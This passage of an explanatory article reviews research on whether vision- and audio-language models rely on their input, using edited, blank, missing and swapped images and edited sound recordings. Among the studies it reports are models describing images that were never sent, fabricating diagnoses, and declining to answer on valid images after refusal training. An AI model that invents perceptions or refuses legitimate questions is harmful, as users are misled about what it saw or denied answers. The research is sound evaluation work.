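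Their main score requires success with both instructions. Let a_I be the answer that the image supports and a_K the answer from general knowledge. A model passes on an example only if

P(a_I) > P(a_K) when told to consider only the image, and
P(a_K) > P(a_I) when told to ignore it.

A model that ignores the instruction prefers the same answer both times and scores 0%, while random choices would score 25%. Six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families averaged 14.7%. They favoured the image's answer in 45.7% of cases when told to use the image, and the answer from knowledge in 68.9% when told to ignore it. Models leaned towards the image for colour and size, but towards their knowledge for count, weight, and place and time.

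The wording problem affects this test too. The horse example combines "Consider only the image" with "How many legs does a horse have?", so the instruction refers to the picture but the question is about horses in general. This can't explain the whole failure, though. When Li and colleagues replaced each image with a sentence stating the same unusual fact, the models followed the sentence in 73.9% of cases, 28 percentage points more often than they followed the image. Part of that gap may arise because the sentence states the answer, while a model has to extract it from an image.

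### Shifting the balance

Li and colleagues tried two ways to improve control. One was to fine-tune the models on examples about place and time with both instructions, which raised the average score across all five subjects from 14.7% to 52.7%. Scores for colour rose sharply even though the training included no colour questions. Scores for count and weight improved least.

The second method changes the model's internal activity while it answers. The researchers first copied activity from a run with one instruction into a run with the other, layer by layer, to find where this changed the answer. In all six fine-tuned models, a limited band of layers had this effect. They then learned a direction, a vector u of length 1, that separates the two instructions. If h is the model's internal vector at the last token of the question, the method replaces it with

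h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

The first two terms remove the component of h along the direction u, and the last replaces it with a chosen amount, c. Depending on its value, c shifts the model towards the image or towards general knowledge. Applying this edit to the original models, without any written instruction, raised the average score to 37.7%, while using a random direction instead of u lowered it to 5.9%. Someone still has to choose the value of c that suits each question.

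The method can work only if the evidence in the picture reaches the language model. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a system on ordinary photographs to redraw pictures from the visual tokens in a model's final layer, then gave it the tokens from edited animal pictures. People counted the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures, although the three small models tested had almost always answered wrongly about the edited pictures themselves.

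*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) looked for the correct answer by sampling repeatedly. If p of a model's n sampled answers give the familiar fact, the chance that k answers drawn from them all do so is

C(p, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If eight of ten answers are "four", the chance is 80% for one draw and 28/45, or 62%, for two. As k rose from one to eight, this chance fell by 14 to 18 points for the three models tested, and the chance of at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 points. The paper concludes that the models have the evidence but suppress it. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly, however, so the redrawn pictures are stronger evidence.

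### Can "four" be a reasonable answer?

Suppose one horse photograph in 100,000 shows five legs, and a model mistakes four legs for five once in 1,000 photographs. Among 100,000 photographs, the model will see five legs on about 100 normal horses and on one that really has five. When it seems to see five legs, it should therefore answer "four", which will be right about 99% of the time. The extra leg might also be a fault in the picture, and the user may want to know about the animal rather than the picture.

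This reasoning depends on edited pictures being rare. If the model learns that one picture in ten has an extra leg, about 10,000 of the 100,000 pictures will really show five legs, and only 90 normal pictures will be misread as showing five. "Five" is then right about 99% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they actually saw. Accuracy on edited images rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%. "Four" could still be the better answer for a model that misread images much more often, but the problem would then be its poor perception.

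People had little difficulty with the same pictures. In *CounterCount*, their accuracy was 98.9% on normal images and 97.5% on edited ones. These figures overstate individual accuracy, because each answer is the majority vote of 25 people. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of ten images were edited, so they knew to expect strange counts. The comparison with the warning is fairer because the warning alerts the models too. People scored 97.8% in that comparison. Vo and colleagues tested 78 people on the animals under various time limits and found that two seconds with a picture was enough for almost perfect counts.

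A model has more reason to rely on what it already knows when an edit removes something. If a photograph shows three of a cat's legs, the fourth may be hidden behind the others, whereas an added leg is in plain view. This may be one reason why models in *CounterCount* gave the familiar count for 64% to 67% of images with something removed, but only 22% to 36% of images with something added. However, Alzahrani and colleagues required the edited area to be fully visible, and they suggest that models overlook missing parts more easily than added ones.

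## What do missing, blank and swapped images reveal?

The edits described so far changed one detail of a picture. A tester can also remove the whole picture, replace it with a plain grey or black rectangle, or swap in the picture from another question. A program can make these changes to every question in an existing benchmark without an image editor. But the program doesn't supply new gold answers, so the tester has to decide what a reliable model should do in each case.

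### The right response to each edit

Suppose the question is again "How many cups are on the table?"

| What the model receives | What the edit tests | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | How far the words lead to the answer | Point out that there is no picture |
| A grey rectangle | The same, but with visual tokens present | Point out that the picture is blank |
| A photograph of another table | Whether the answer depends on this particular picture | Count the cups on the other table |
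| A photograph of a beach | Whether the model notices that the picture doesn't fit the question | Point out that there is no table |

If the other table also has three cups, the right answer is still "three". A swap therefore changes the right answer to some questions but not others, and the tester has to work out the new answers to know which.

Removing an image and blanking it can give quite different results. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tried both on 400 medical questions. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 34.5% correctly without an image and 43.5% with a grey one. A version with extra training on medical images answered 54.8% correctly without an image and 46.3% with a grey one. The trained version seems far better at answering from the text when there is no image, although the two versions score similarly with grey images.

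Some prompts don't allow the model to say that an image is missing. One of the two prompts in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tells the model to reply with an option letter only. A language model then judges whether the reply mentions a missing image or expresses doubt, which a lone "B" can't do. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar problem with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. When OpenAI removed the images, GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to invent an answer, partly because some prompts had strict requirements such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of declining.

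### Describing pictures that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how often models fail to point out that a picture is missing. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any pictures. One asked for the number on a licence plate. GPT-5 then judged the responses. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models of late 2025, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. (*Mirage Probes* (2026) also applies the term to responses to real images, which it labels by comparing a model's answers with and without the image.)

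The models invented specific details. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a nonexistent crowd.

The wording around the question had a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In the companies' own chat interfaces, models noticed the missing image more often, but they mostly failed to notice it when the message included "Number of attachments: 1". A reliable model should notice when it has received no image, even if the user claims to have sent one.

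Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it called the image normal or declined to answer. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which encourages the model to name a disease, so this bias may be weaker with neutral wording. Even so, if a picture fails to upload, the model could invent an urgent finding.

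### How much accuracy survives without images

When Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks without the images or videos, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. For five of the six benchmarks, the prompt required the model to select exactly one answer, which ruled out declining. These results show how well models can answer from the text, not how readily they claim to see something.

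The percentages also include lucky guesses, so they need the chance correction described earlier. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the microscopy questions in MicroVQA without images and 61.5% with them, a raw ratio of 71%. As each question has five options, the corrected figure is

(0.438 − 0.20) / (0.615 − 0.20) ≈ 0.57.

For Gemini 3 Pro, the same correction reduces the figure from 47% to 25%. Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. Their own counts seem to contradict this, since Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% of MicroVQA right without images and gained another 36.7 points with them.

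Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from familiarity with the benchmarks. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the dataset, which suggests it had learned patterns in these questions or had seen some of them in training. The prompts in the main comparison named the dataset.

Asadi and colleagues then tested how much a model could learn from such patterns. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that many of the answers can be predicted from the text of the questions. It is much weaker evidence about how the leading models reach their answers, since the small model had been trained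 on questions from the same source.

Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. On all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tried, GPT-5.1 was less accurate under this instruction than when they simply left the image out. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. A "guess" prompt can therefore miss questions that a model can answer without the image.

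Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but draws on hidden patterns when it behaves as if it had an image. They acknowledge that this is an inference. The guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason, and they tested only one model and one wording, so the difference could have a simpler cause.

### Deleting the questions that models can answer blind

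B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for removing from a benchmark the questions that models can answer without the images. The tester runs every candidate model without images, deletes each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. An optional step, which they skipped, also deletes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.

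The researchers applied the method to three models and three benchmarks. One benchmark, MedXpertQA-MM, contains expert-level medical questions. Another, MMMU-Pro, already excluded questions that text-only models could solve.

| Benchmark (questions left) | Model | No images | Images, all questions | Images, questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (240 of 1,042) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
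| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (514 of 2,000) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (428 of 1,730) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

B-Clean deleted about three quarters of each benchmark, but it would have deleted a large share even if the models had only guessed. If three models guess at random and independently on a question with four options, the chance that all three get it wrong is (3/4)³ = 27/64, or about 42%. The method would therefore delete about 58% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. It deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro. With five options, it would delete about 49% by chance, compared with the 77% it deleted from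 MicroVQA. Adding models increases the share deleted by chance, and ten random guessers would leave only about 6% of a four-option benchmark.

The three models' correct answers on MicroVQA also overlapped very little. If the text had simply given away some of the answers, the models should have tended to get the same questions right. With three unrelated models of the same accuracies, 79% of the questions would have been deleted, almost the same as the actual figure. On MMMU-Pro, 85% would have been deleted with unrelated models, ten points more than actually were, so shared clues probably matter more there.

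The remaining questions are a biased sample because all three models got every one of them wrong without the image. One of these models would score 0% if it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, whereas guessing among five options would score 20% on average. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, slightly below that chance level. With only 240 questions, the shortfall could be due to chance, but a model that sometimes relies on its language prior would be expected to do badly on questions selected because that prior was wrong.

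Deletion also removes easy questions. If three of the four options are implausible, a model is more likely to be right both with and without the image. So we can't work out how much of GPT-5.1's original score came from ignoring the images just from the fall from 61.5% to 15.4%.

Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on both MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The two models are now 1.1 points, or about five questions, apart on MMMU-Pro and about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM. Both gaps are too small to establish a new order.

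Edited pairs make deletion unnecessary, because the tester can keep each question and add a partner for its image.

### Swapping in another question's image

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) used swapped images in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning*. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one with extra training on text-only medical questions, and one with extra training on medical questions with images. Both kinds of training used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

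They took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and asked each question with its own image, with a grey image and with a random image from the same benchmark. They calculated three scores:

- Visual reliance score = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with the random image
- Blank drop = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with the grey image
- Image sensitivity = share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the random image replaces the right one

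Image sensitivity is a flip rate, while the other two scores compare accuracies and always use the gold answer for the original image.

| Version | Accuracy | Visual reliance score | Blank drop | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 0.127 | 0.130 | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 0.105 | 0.115 | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 0.100 | 0.125 | 39.8% |

The version trained on images had the highest accuracy and the lowest image sensitivity. Zafar, Murali and Vashist conclude that rewarding only correct answers raises accuracy while making the model depend less on the image. They add that the 60.2% of answers that stayed the same "ignore image content entirely".

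That last claim doesn't follow, because a random swap often leaves the gold answer unchanged. Suppose a benchmark consists of yes/no questions, half with each answer, and every image suits every question. A perfect model would change its answer after only half of the swaps. More generally, if the possible answers occur with frequencies p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, a perfect model's image sensitivity would be

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²).

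When images are swapped at random, a perfect model would change its answers to yes/no questions 50% of the time if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and 32% of the time if one of them is correct 80% of the time. The original model changed its answers 48.2% of the time, close to the perfect model's rate on balanced questions, but it answered only 56.5% of the questions correctly.

In real benchmarks, a random image may show a different organ, in which case the model should decline to answer, and that would count as a change. The best possible score also depends on the mix of question types. The original model's image sensitivity was 63% on PMC-VQA, where questions have several options, and 42% to 45% on the other three benchmarks. We can't tell how far any of these scores falls below the best possible score without knowing the correct response to each swapped image.

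On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of questions about medical scans, the model's image sensitivity fell after training on images. It changed its answer on 29 of the 100 questions, down from 43, but its visual reliance score rose from 0.09 to 0.17. Zafar, Murali and Vashist suggest that the model may have learned better text shortcuts. But the text is the same with both images, so answers that depend only on the text would be equally accurate with either one.

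Another explanation is that the trained model made fewer accidental changes. Its accuracy was 17 points lower with the random images, so at least 17 of its 29 changed answers went from right to wrong, as one would expect if it was using the correct image. The original model changed 43 answers, but its number of correct answers fell by only 9. Many of its changes may have come from general instability, which a control edit would have measured. With only 100 questions, though, the difference between the 9-point and 17-point drops could be chance.

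The same uncertainty affects the most striking result. On PathVQA, a benchmark of pathology images, the version trained only on text scored 65% with random images and 56% with the right ones. Zafar, Murali and Vashist suggest that the right images disrupted text patterns the model had learned. But the 95% confidence interval for the visual reliance score of −0.09 runs from −0.21 to 0.05, which includes zero, so the model may have done no better with random images.

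They also counted responses in which the model described something visual but gave the same answer after the image was swapped. These made up 38% to 43% of responses, and the paper calls them hallucinated visual reasoning. But a response can fit this definition without being hallucinated. If both scans show a normal liver, for example, a model can describe the first accurately and correctly give the same answer for the second.

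*When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Cohere Labs Community's summary of the work for general readers, gives a clearer example because the right response is known. The question is "Is the liver normal?", but the model gets a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The version trained on images declined to give a definite answer. The version trained on text said that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still called the liver normal.

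### Training models to respond to the image

Zafar and colleagues tried to correct the problem with a training method called CORAL. For each training question, they found a hard negative, which is a very similar image with a different recorded answer. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a further 0.5 if its answer changed when the similar image replaced the original.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Same answer after shuffling |
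|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| After CORAL training | 63.3% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

Accuracy with images rose by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). But accuracy without images rose by more than twice as much, so the benefit of having the image fell from 22 points to 12.5. The trained model also kept its answer more often when the image was shuffled, which Zafar and colleagues acknowledge is unfavourable. Some of the training data came from the test benchmarks, including PMC-VQA, which had the largest gain (15 points).

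The reward may explain part of this, since it requires only that the answer change, not that the new answer be right. The "different answer" also seems to belong to the similar image's own question. If one scan comes with "Is the heart enlarged?" and another with "Is there a fracture?", their answers can differ even when the first question has the same answer for both scans. Some of the paired images have a similarity score of 1.00, the score that two copies of the same picture would get. In such cases, the model may have earned a reward for changing an answer that should have stayed the same.

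The two papers also describe shuffling differently. Zafar, Murali and Vashist say they replaced each image with one from another question. The later paper reports the same scores for the same three models, but describes shuffling as rearranging small patches within each image. At least one description must be wrong. If the patches were rearranged, the calculation for balanced yes/no questions doesn't apply, and the model should often have declined to answer.

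In *SIVA-RL*, Tang, Ning and colleagues (2026) took 906 questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the images with black ones. The model still answered 32.2% of the questions correctly. They therefore considered it a mistake to train a model to respond to every damaged image in the same way, and chose how to train on each edited image based on the edit's effect.

Their method copies patches from one part of a picture over patches elsewhere in it. A frozen copy of the model answers the question four times with each version, and the method calculates

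Δ = average reward with the original image − average reward with the damaged image.

Training pushes the model's probabilities for the two versions apart if the model usually answers correctly with the original and Δ is large, and keeps them together if Δ is close to zero.

Tang and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two forms of reinforcement learning. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 3.58 to 8.24 points higher than with the same reinforcement learning alone. In all four comparisons, the gain was larger on the benchmarks that depend most on the image. This is consistent with better use of images, but accuracy can't confirm it. Tang and colleagues did not test the models with edits that change the gold answer.

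The method may also reinforce answers that don't depend on the image. If a model answers from its language prior, damaging the image won't lower its score, so Δ will be near zero and training will encourage the model to keep that answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a stable answer may come from the language prior, and they use Δ only to decide how to train, not as proof that the model used the image. They also say their gains on medical questions need checking with blank images and with text alone.

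Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, address the missing-image problem directly. They first explain why ordinary training permits it. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H measure how uncertain the answer is. If the best possible model that ignores images has training error L_text, and the best possible model that uses them has L*, then

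L_text − L* = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

The right-hand side is how much uncertainty about the answer the image removes once the question is known. When the question almost determines the answer, ignoring the image makes predictions hardly any worse. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering as if the right image were there.

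To change this, they trained models on 3,000 questions, each paired with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The models learned to answer when given the right image and decline otherwise. Across 15 training runs with ten models, the mirage rate for black and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages disappeared for black images, and most of those that remained involved wrong images from the same field.

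The models also learned to decline when they shouldn't. Across four runs of the same model with different random seeds, the refusal rate on questions with the right image ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. Wrong images from the same field are difficult for people too. Two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to such images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to black images.

Learning to decline to answer is also different from learning to change an answer when the picture is edited. None of the added training examples pairs a slightly changed picture with a new correct answer, so a model could learn to say that there is no table in a beach photo and still answer "three" when a fourth cup is added to a picture of three cups.

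## How are recordings of sounds edited, and do models follow the edit?

A recording of a street might contain a barking dog, a car horn and traffic at the same moment. In a photograph, a cup hides the part of the table behind it, but in a recording, overlapping sounds add together. To change the answer to "Is a dog barking?", an editor has to remove the bark and leave the horn and traffic unchanged.

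### Overlap, joins and loudness

The simplest edit is masking, which replaces a stretch of the recording with silence. Masking a dog's bark also removes any other sounds, such as a horn or traffic, for as long as the mask lasts. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a model described a goat that wasn't in the recording. The researchers silenced the ten stretches of audio that the model had given most attention when it named the goat, then asked for a new description. The new description no longer mentioned the goat, but it also left out the sound of running water, which was in the original recording.

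Cutting and pasting causes a second problem. Where two pieces of audio meet, the waveform can jump abruptly, and a listener hears a click. A crossfade prevents this by fading the old sound out while fading the new one in. During the overlap,

output = (1 − w) × old sound + w × new sound,

where w rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Without a crossfade, a model might respond to the click.

Removing a sound also makes the recording quieter. If two unrelated sounds are equally strong, removing one halves the total power, and a model might respond to the lower volume. The tester can turn the edited recording back up, but that makes the remaining sounds louder than in the original, so both versions are worth testing.

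Some editors can change sound recordings by following written instructions, as others do with images. *Bagpiper-Edit* (2026) found that these editors had more difficulty removing a sound from a mixture than adding one. Two of the systems it tested altered the background when they added a sound, while another preserved the original well but mostly failed to add anything. *DirectAudioEdit* (2026) offers 1,089 written edits for testing such systems, split evenly between additions, removals and replacements. People discarded ambiguous or unrealistic edits. As with images, a tester would still have to check each result.

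### Building a recording from separate sounds

A tester can avoid most of these problems by building the recording from stems, which are separate recordings of each sound. To remove the dog, the tester leaves out its stem and adds the others together again. This leaves no gap to fill, unlike removing an object from a photograph.

*Scaper* (Salamon, MacConnell and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely used tool for this. The tool builds a soundscape, a recording of a whole scene, in four steps.

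1. It picks a background recording and sets its loudness.
2. For each foreground sound, it picks a clip, a starting time, a duration and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the strength of the sound relative to the background.
3. It adjusts the loudness of each clip and adds it to the background.
4. It saves a list of every sound it added, with its start and end times.

In terms of power, the SNR in decibels (dB) is

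SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the sound / power of the background).

At +10 dB the sound has ten times the power of the background, at 0 dB the two have equal power, and at −5 dB the sound has about a third of the background's power. Scaper itself measures perceived loudness, because two sounds with the same peak level can differ in how loud they seem.

To make an edited pair, the tester changes one entry in the list and rebuilds the soundscape. Salamon and colleagues similarly rebuilt 2,000 soundscapes eight times, changing only the signal-to-noise ratio. As the sounds got louder, a sound detector found more of them but also raised more false alarms. Its overall score hardly changed, so a tester who looked only at that score would have missed both effects.

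The list gives the gold answers, but some of the sounds on it may be inaudible. When Salamon and colleagues asked people to label soundscapes, the labelers missed more sounds as the overlap increased. The background can also contain sounds that aren't on the list, so Salamon and colleagues used a synthetic hum instead of a street recording as the background for their main dataset.

### Replacing one sound with another

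In *Beyond Answer Changes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Scaper to build 600 ten-second soundscapes. Each has a city background, one sound that the question is about, and another sound at a different time. The sounds belong to 33 classes and have a nominal SNR of +10 dB, so they should be easy to hear. The model has to say which of two named sounds, such as a dog or a siren, is present. Each question is asked twice, with the order of the options swapped, which gives 1,200 trials per model for each kind of edit.

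The main edit replaces the sound the question asks about with the sound named in the other answer option. If a siren replaces the dog, the correct answer changes from "dog" to "siren". But the siren also comes from a different recording, with its own microphone, room and rhythm, and it overwrites part of the background. Measuring how much these other changes affect the model's answer requires a control edit, as with the medical vignettes discussed earlier.

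As a control, Wang and colleagues inserted a different recording of a dog into the same interval, using the same procedure to fit the clip, set its level and crossfade it. They also checked for traces of editing. The median difference in background noise between the original and replaced intervals was below 1 dB, and the jumps at the joins were at most three times as large as those in the original.

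They added four more edits. One removes the other sound, one rewrites a stretch that contains only background, and one silences the whole recording. The last, a sham edit, runs the original sound through the whole editing process and puts it back where it was. The table shows how often each edit changed a model's answer.

| Edit | Right answer | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Fun-Audio-Chat-8B |
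|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with the other class | Changes | 73.2% | 70.3% | 65.3% |
| Replace with the same class | Stays | 12.3% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| Remove the other sound | Stays | 5.5% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Rewrite some background | Stays | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Sham edit | Stays | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Silence everything | Neither option | 44.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

Sham edits changed under 1% of answers, so the editing software itself has almost no effect. Replacing a sound with another recording of the same class changed 12% to 16% of answers, probably because some barks, for example, are harder to recognise than others. Changing the class changed 65% to 73% of answers, and subtracting the same-class changes leaves an effect of 50 to 61 percentage points. A tester who used only sham edits as a control might overstate this effect.

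One replacement might still alter the sound more than the other, so Wang and colleagues looked at 236 soundscapes where both had altered the spectrogram by similar amounts. For the two Qwen models, the difference between the replacements' flip rates was 62 and 53 points on these soundscapes, compared with 61 and 58 on the full set, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result.

With only two options, pair accuracy follows from the published figures. If the answer stays the same, exactly one of the two answers is right, so

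pair accuracy = ½ × (accuracy before + accuracy after − share of unchanged answers).

For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this is ½ × (0.882 + 0.845 − 0.268) ≈ 73%. The same calculation gives 70% for the smaller Qwen model and 65% for Fun-Audio-Chat. These figures nearly match the flip rates because the models almost never went from one wrong answer to the other, which would mean answering "siren" for the dog and then "dog" for the siren.

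Some of the remaining failures involve sounds that the model couldn't recognise. Wang and colleagues therefore also report selective accuracy, which covers only trials where the model was right about both the original and the same-class replacement. Between 74% and 81% of trials qualified. In these, the models correctly named the new sound 82%, 80% and 74% of the time. So even when a model had recognised the dog in two recordings, it still answered "dog" for the siren about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

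The flip rate was higher for the change of class than for the control in all 33 classes, though the difference was only 3.8 points for one class with one model. All three models are small, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic soundscapes are less realistic than natural recordings. The sounds were fairly loud, and the foreground sounds never overlapped. The results show that small models can usually follow a clear edit, but not how well they handle a crowded recording.

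### Why silence is hard to interpret

Silencing the recordings changed only 43% to 46% of answers, but the unchanged answers don't show that the models ignored the sound. Neither option is right for a silent recording, so even a perfect listener who had to choose would be guessing. Random guesses would match the listener's earlier answers about half the time. So would picking "A" every time, because each question appears with the options in both orders.

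Silence can also affect a model's answers. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave audio-language models written reasoning questions together with irrelevant audio. Silence made the answers about as unstable as synthetic noise did. So when silencing a sound changes an answer, the silence itself may have contributed, along with the loss of evidence.

The same problem affects attempts to measure how many benchmark questions models can answer without listening. In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) replaced each recording with 30 seconds of silence and tested five models on three benchmarks. Average accuracy was 49.8% on a 1,000-question version of MMAU (guessing would give 25.5%), 36.6% on MMAR (29.3%) and 37.8% on MMSU (25.0%).

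Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, left the audio out. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MMAU was 48.7%, about the same as the 48.5% that He and colleagues found with silence. On MMAR, however, the same model scored 41.3% without audio and 32.4% with silence, while Qwen2-Audio scored 26.0% without audio and 33.1% with silence. The two teams also graded answers differently, so silence may not explain all of the difference, but removing the audio and replacing it with silence clearly aren't interchangeable.

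Foo and colleagues report that eight models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy without audio. The last column below applies the earlier correction for lucky guesses to their average scores.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72% | 42% |

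If chance is 29.3%, as He and colleagues calculate, the MMAR figure falls further, to 18%. Models can still answer too many of these questions from the text alone. One MMAU question asks for the source of "the moo sound", which reveals that the answer is a cow. Recordings hardly helped on the environmental-sound questions in MMAU-Pro, where average accuracy was 44.5% with audio and 41.6% without it.

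Asking question writers to avoid such clues doesn't seem to be enough. He and colleagues had a language model write 571,118 training questions and told it to write only questions that required careful listening. For 54.8% of the questions, at least two of three audio-language models still answered correctly when given silence instead of the recording. If the models had guessed independently among four options, that figure would have been about 16%. In roughly a third of the questions answered correctly with silence, the answer followed from the wording. He and colleagues attribute the rest to general knowledge, though some were probably lucky guesses.

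Despite these results, the models may still be able to use sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B kept much of its MMAU accuracy without audio, but it also followed most of the edits in Wang and colleagues' test. The questions in that test named two possible sounds and gave no clue about which was present, so the model had to use the recording to do well.

### Masking part of the recording

Silencing part of a recording can show how much of it a model needs. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) silenced between 20% and 100% of each recording in scattered chunks. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and a version of Audio Flamingo 3 that reasons before answering. Both models' answers stayed fairly stable until more than 60% of the recording was silenced.

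That stability may be correct. If a dog barks throughout a recording, the unmasked 40% still contains barks, so the gold answer is the same and partial masking tests invariance. It tests sensitivity only if the mask removes the evidence for the answer, so the tester has to know where in the recording that evidence is.

Foo and colleagues split recordings into two to five equal pieces and asked models about each piece separately. For environmental sounds in MMAU, average accuracy was 72.8% with the whole recording and 68.3% with half of it. For speech, it fell further, from 67.2% to 57.5%. An edit to one half of a recording may therefore leave enough evidence in the other half to answer the question.

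They also report that, among questions a model got right only with audio, 3.0% to 4.2% needed the whole recording. That figure is less reliable, because a question counted as needing only a piece of the recording if the model answered correctly from any single piece. A model that guessed among four options for each of five pieces would be right at least once about 76% of the time.

When Mousavi and colleagues silenced entire recordings, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning often still described sounds that weren't there, while Qwen2.5-Omni's more often noted that nothing was audible. Another language model rated, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's reasoning matched its reasoning about the original recording. Lower scores are better because the reasoning should change when the sound is removed. For animal sounds, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.01 and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 2.35. The scores were closer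 on MMAU, at 3.65 and 3.39, so Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning often stayed similar there too.

They also added a voice that repeated a wrong answer. The voice doesn't change which animal is in the recording, so the correct answer stays the same. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds nevertheless fell from about 75% to about 25%. Its answers did depend on the audio, but on a part that should not have affected them.

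### Removing each sound in turn

A model can also depend on the wrong part of a recording even when nobody has added anything misleading. Suppose it correctly detects a dog in the street recording. If removing the car horn lowers its confidence more than removing the dog does, its answer seems to depend more on the horn than on the dog.

Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, test for this with a method called TRACE. Like BEAF for images, it removes the object of the question, but it also removes each of the other sounds in turn. The model answers the same yes/no question about every version. Instead of looking only at the answer, TRACE calculates the margin

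M = log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no").

The model answers "yes" when M is above zero. Let m_full be the margin for the whole mixture, m_target the margin with the sound in question removed, and m_rival the lowest margin after removing any one of the other sounds. The ranking statistic is

H = min(m_full, m_rival) − m_target.

If H is above zero, every version that contains the sound has a higher margin than the version without it. Zhang and colleagues call an H of zero or below a ranking failure.

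In one example, Qwen3-Omni-30B received audio of a creaking door mixed with footsteps and was asked whether a door was creaking. The probabilities below cover only the answers "yes" and "no".

| Version | Margin | Probability of "yes" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creak and footsteps | +3.63 | 97% | Yes |
| Creak removed | +2.87 | 95% | No |
| Footsteps removed | +0.88 | 71% | Yes |

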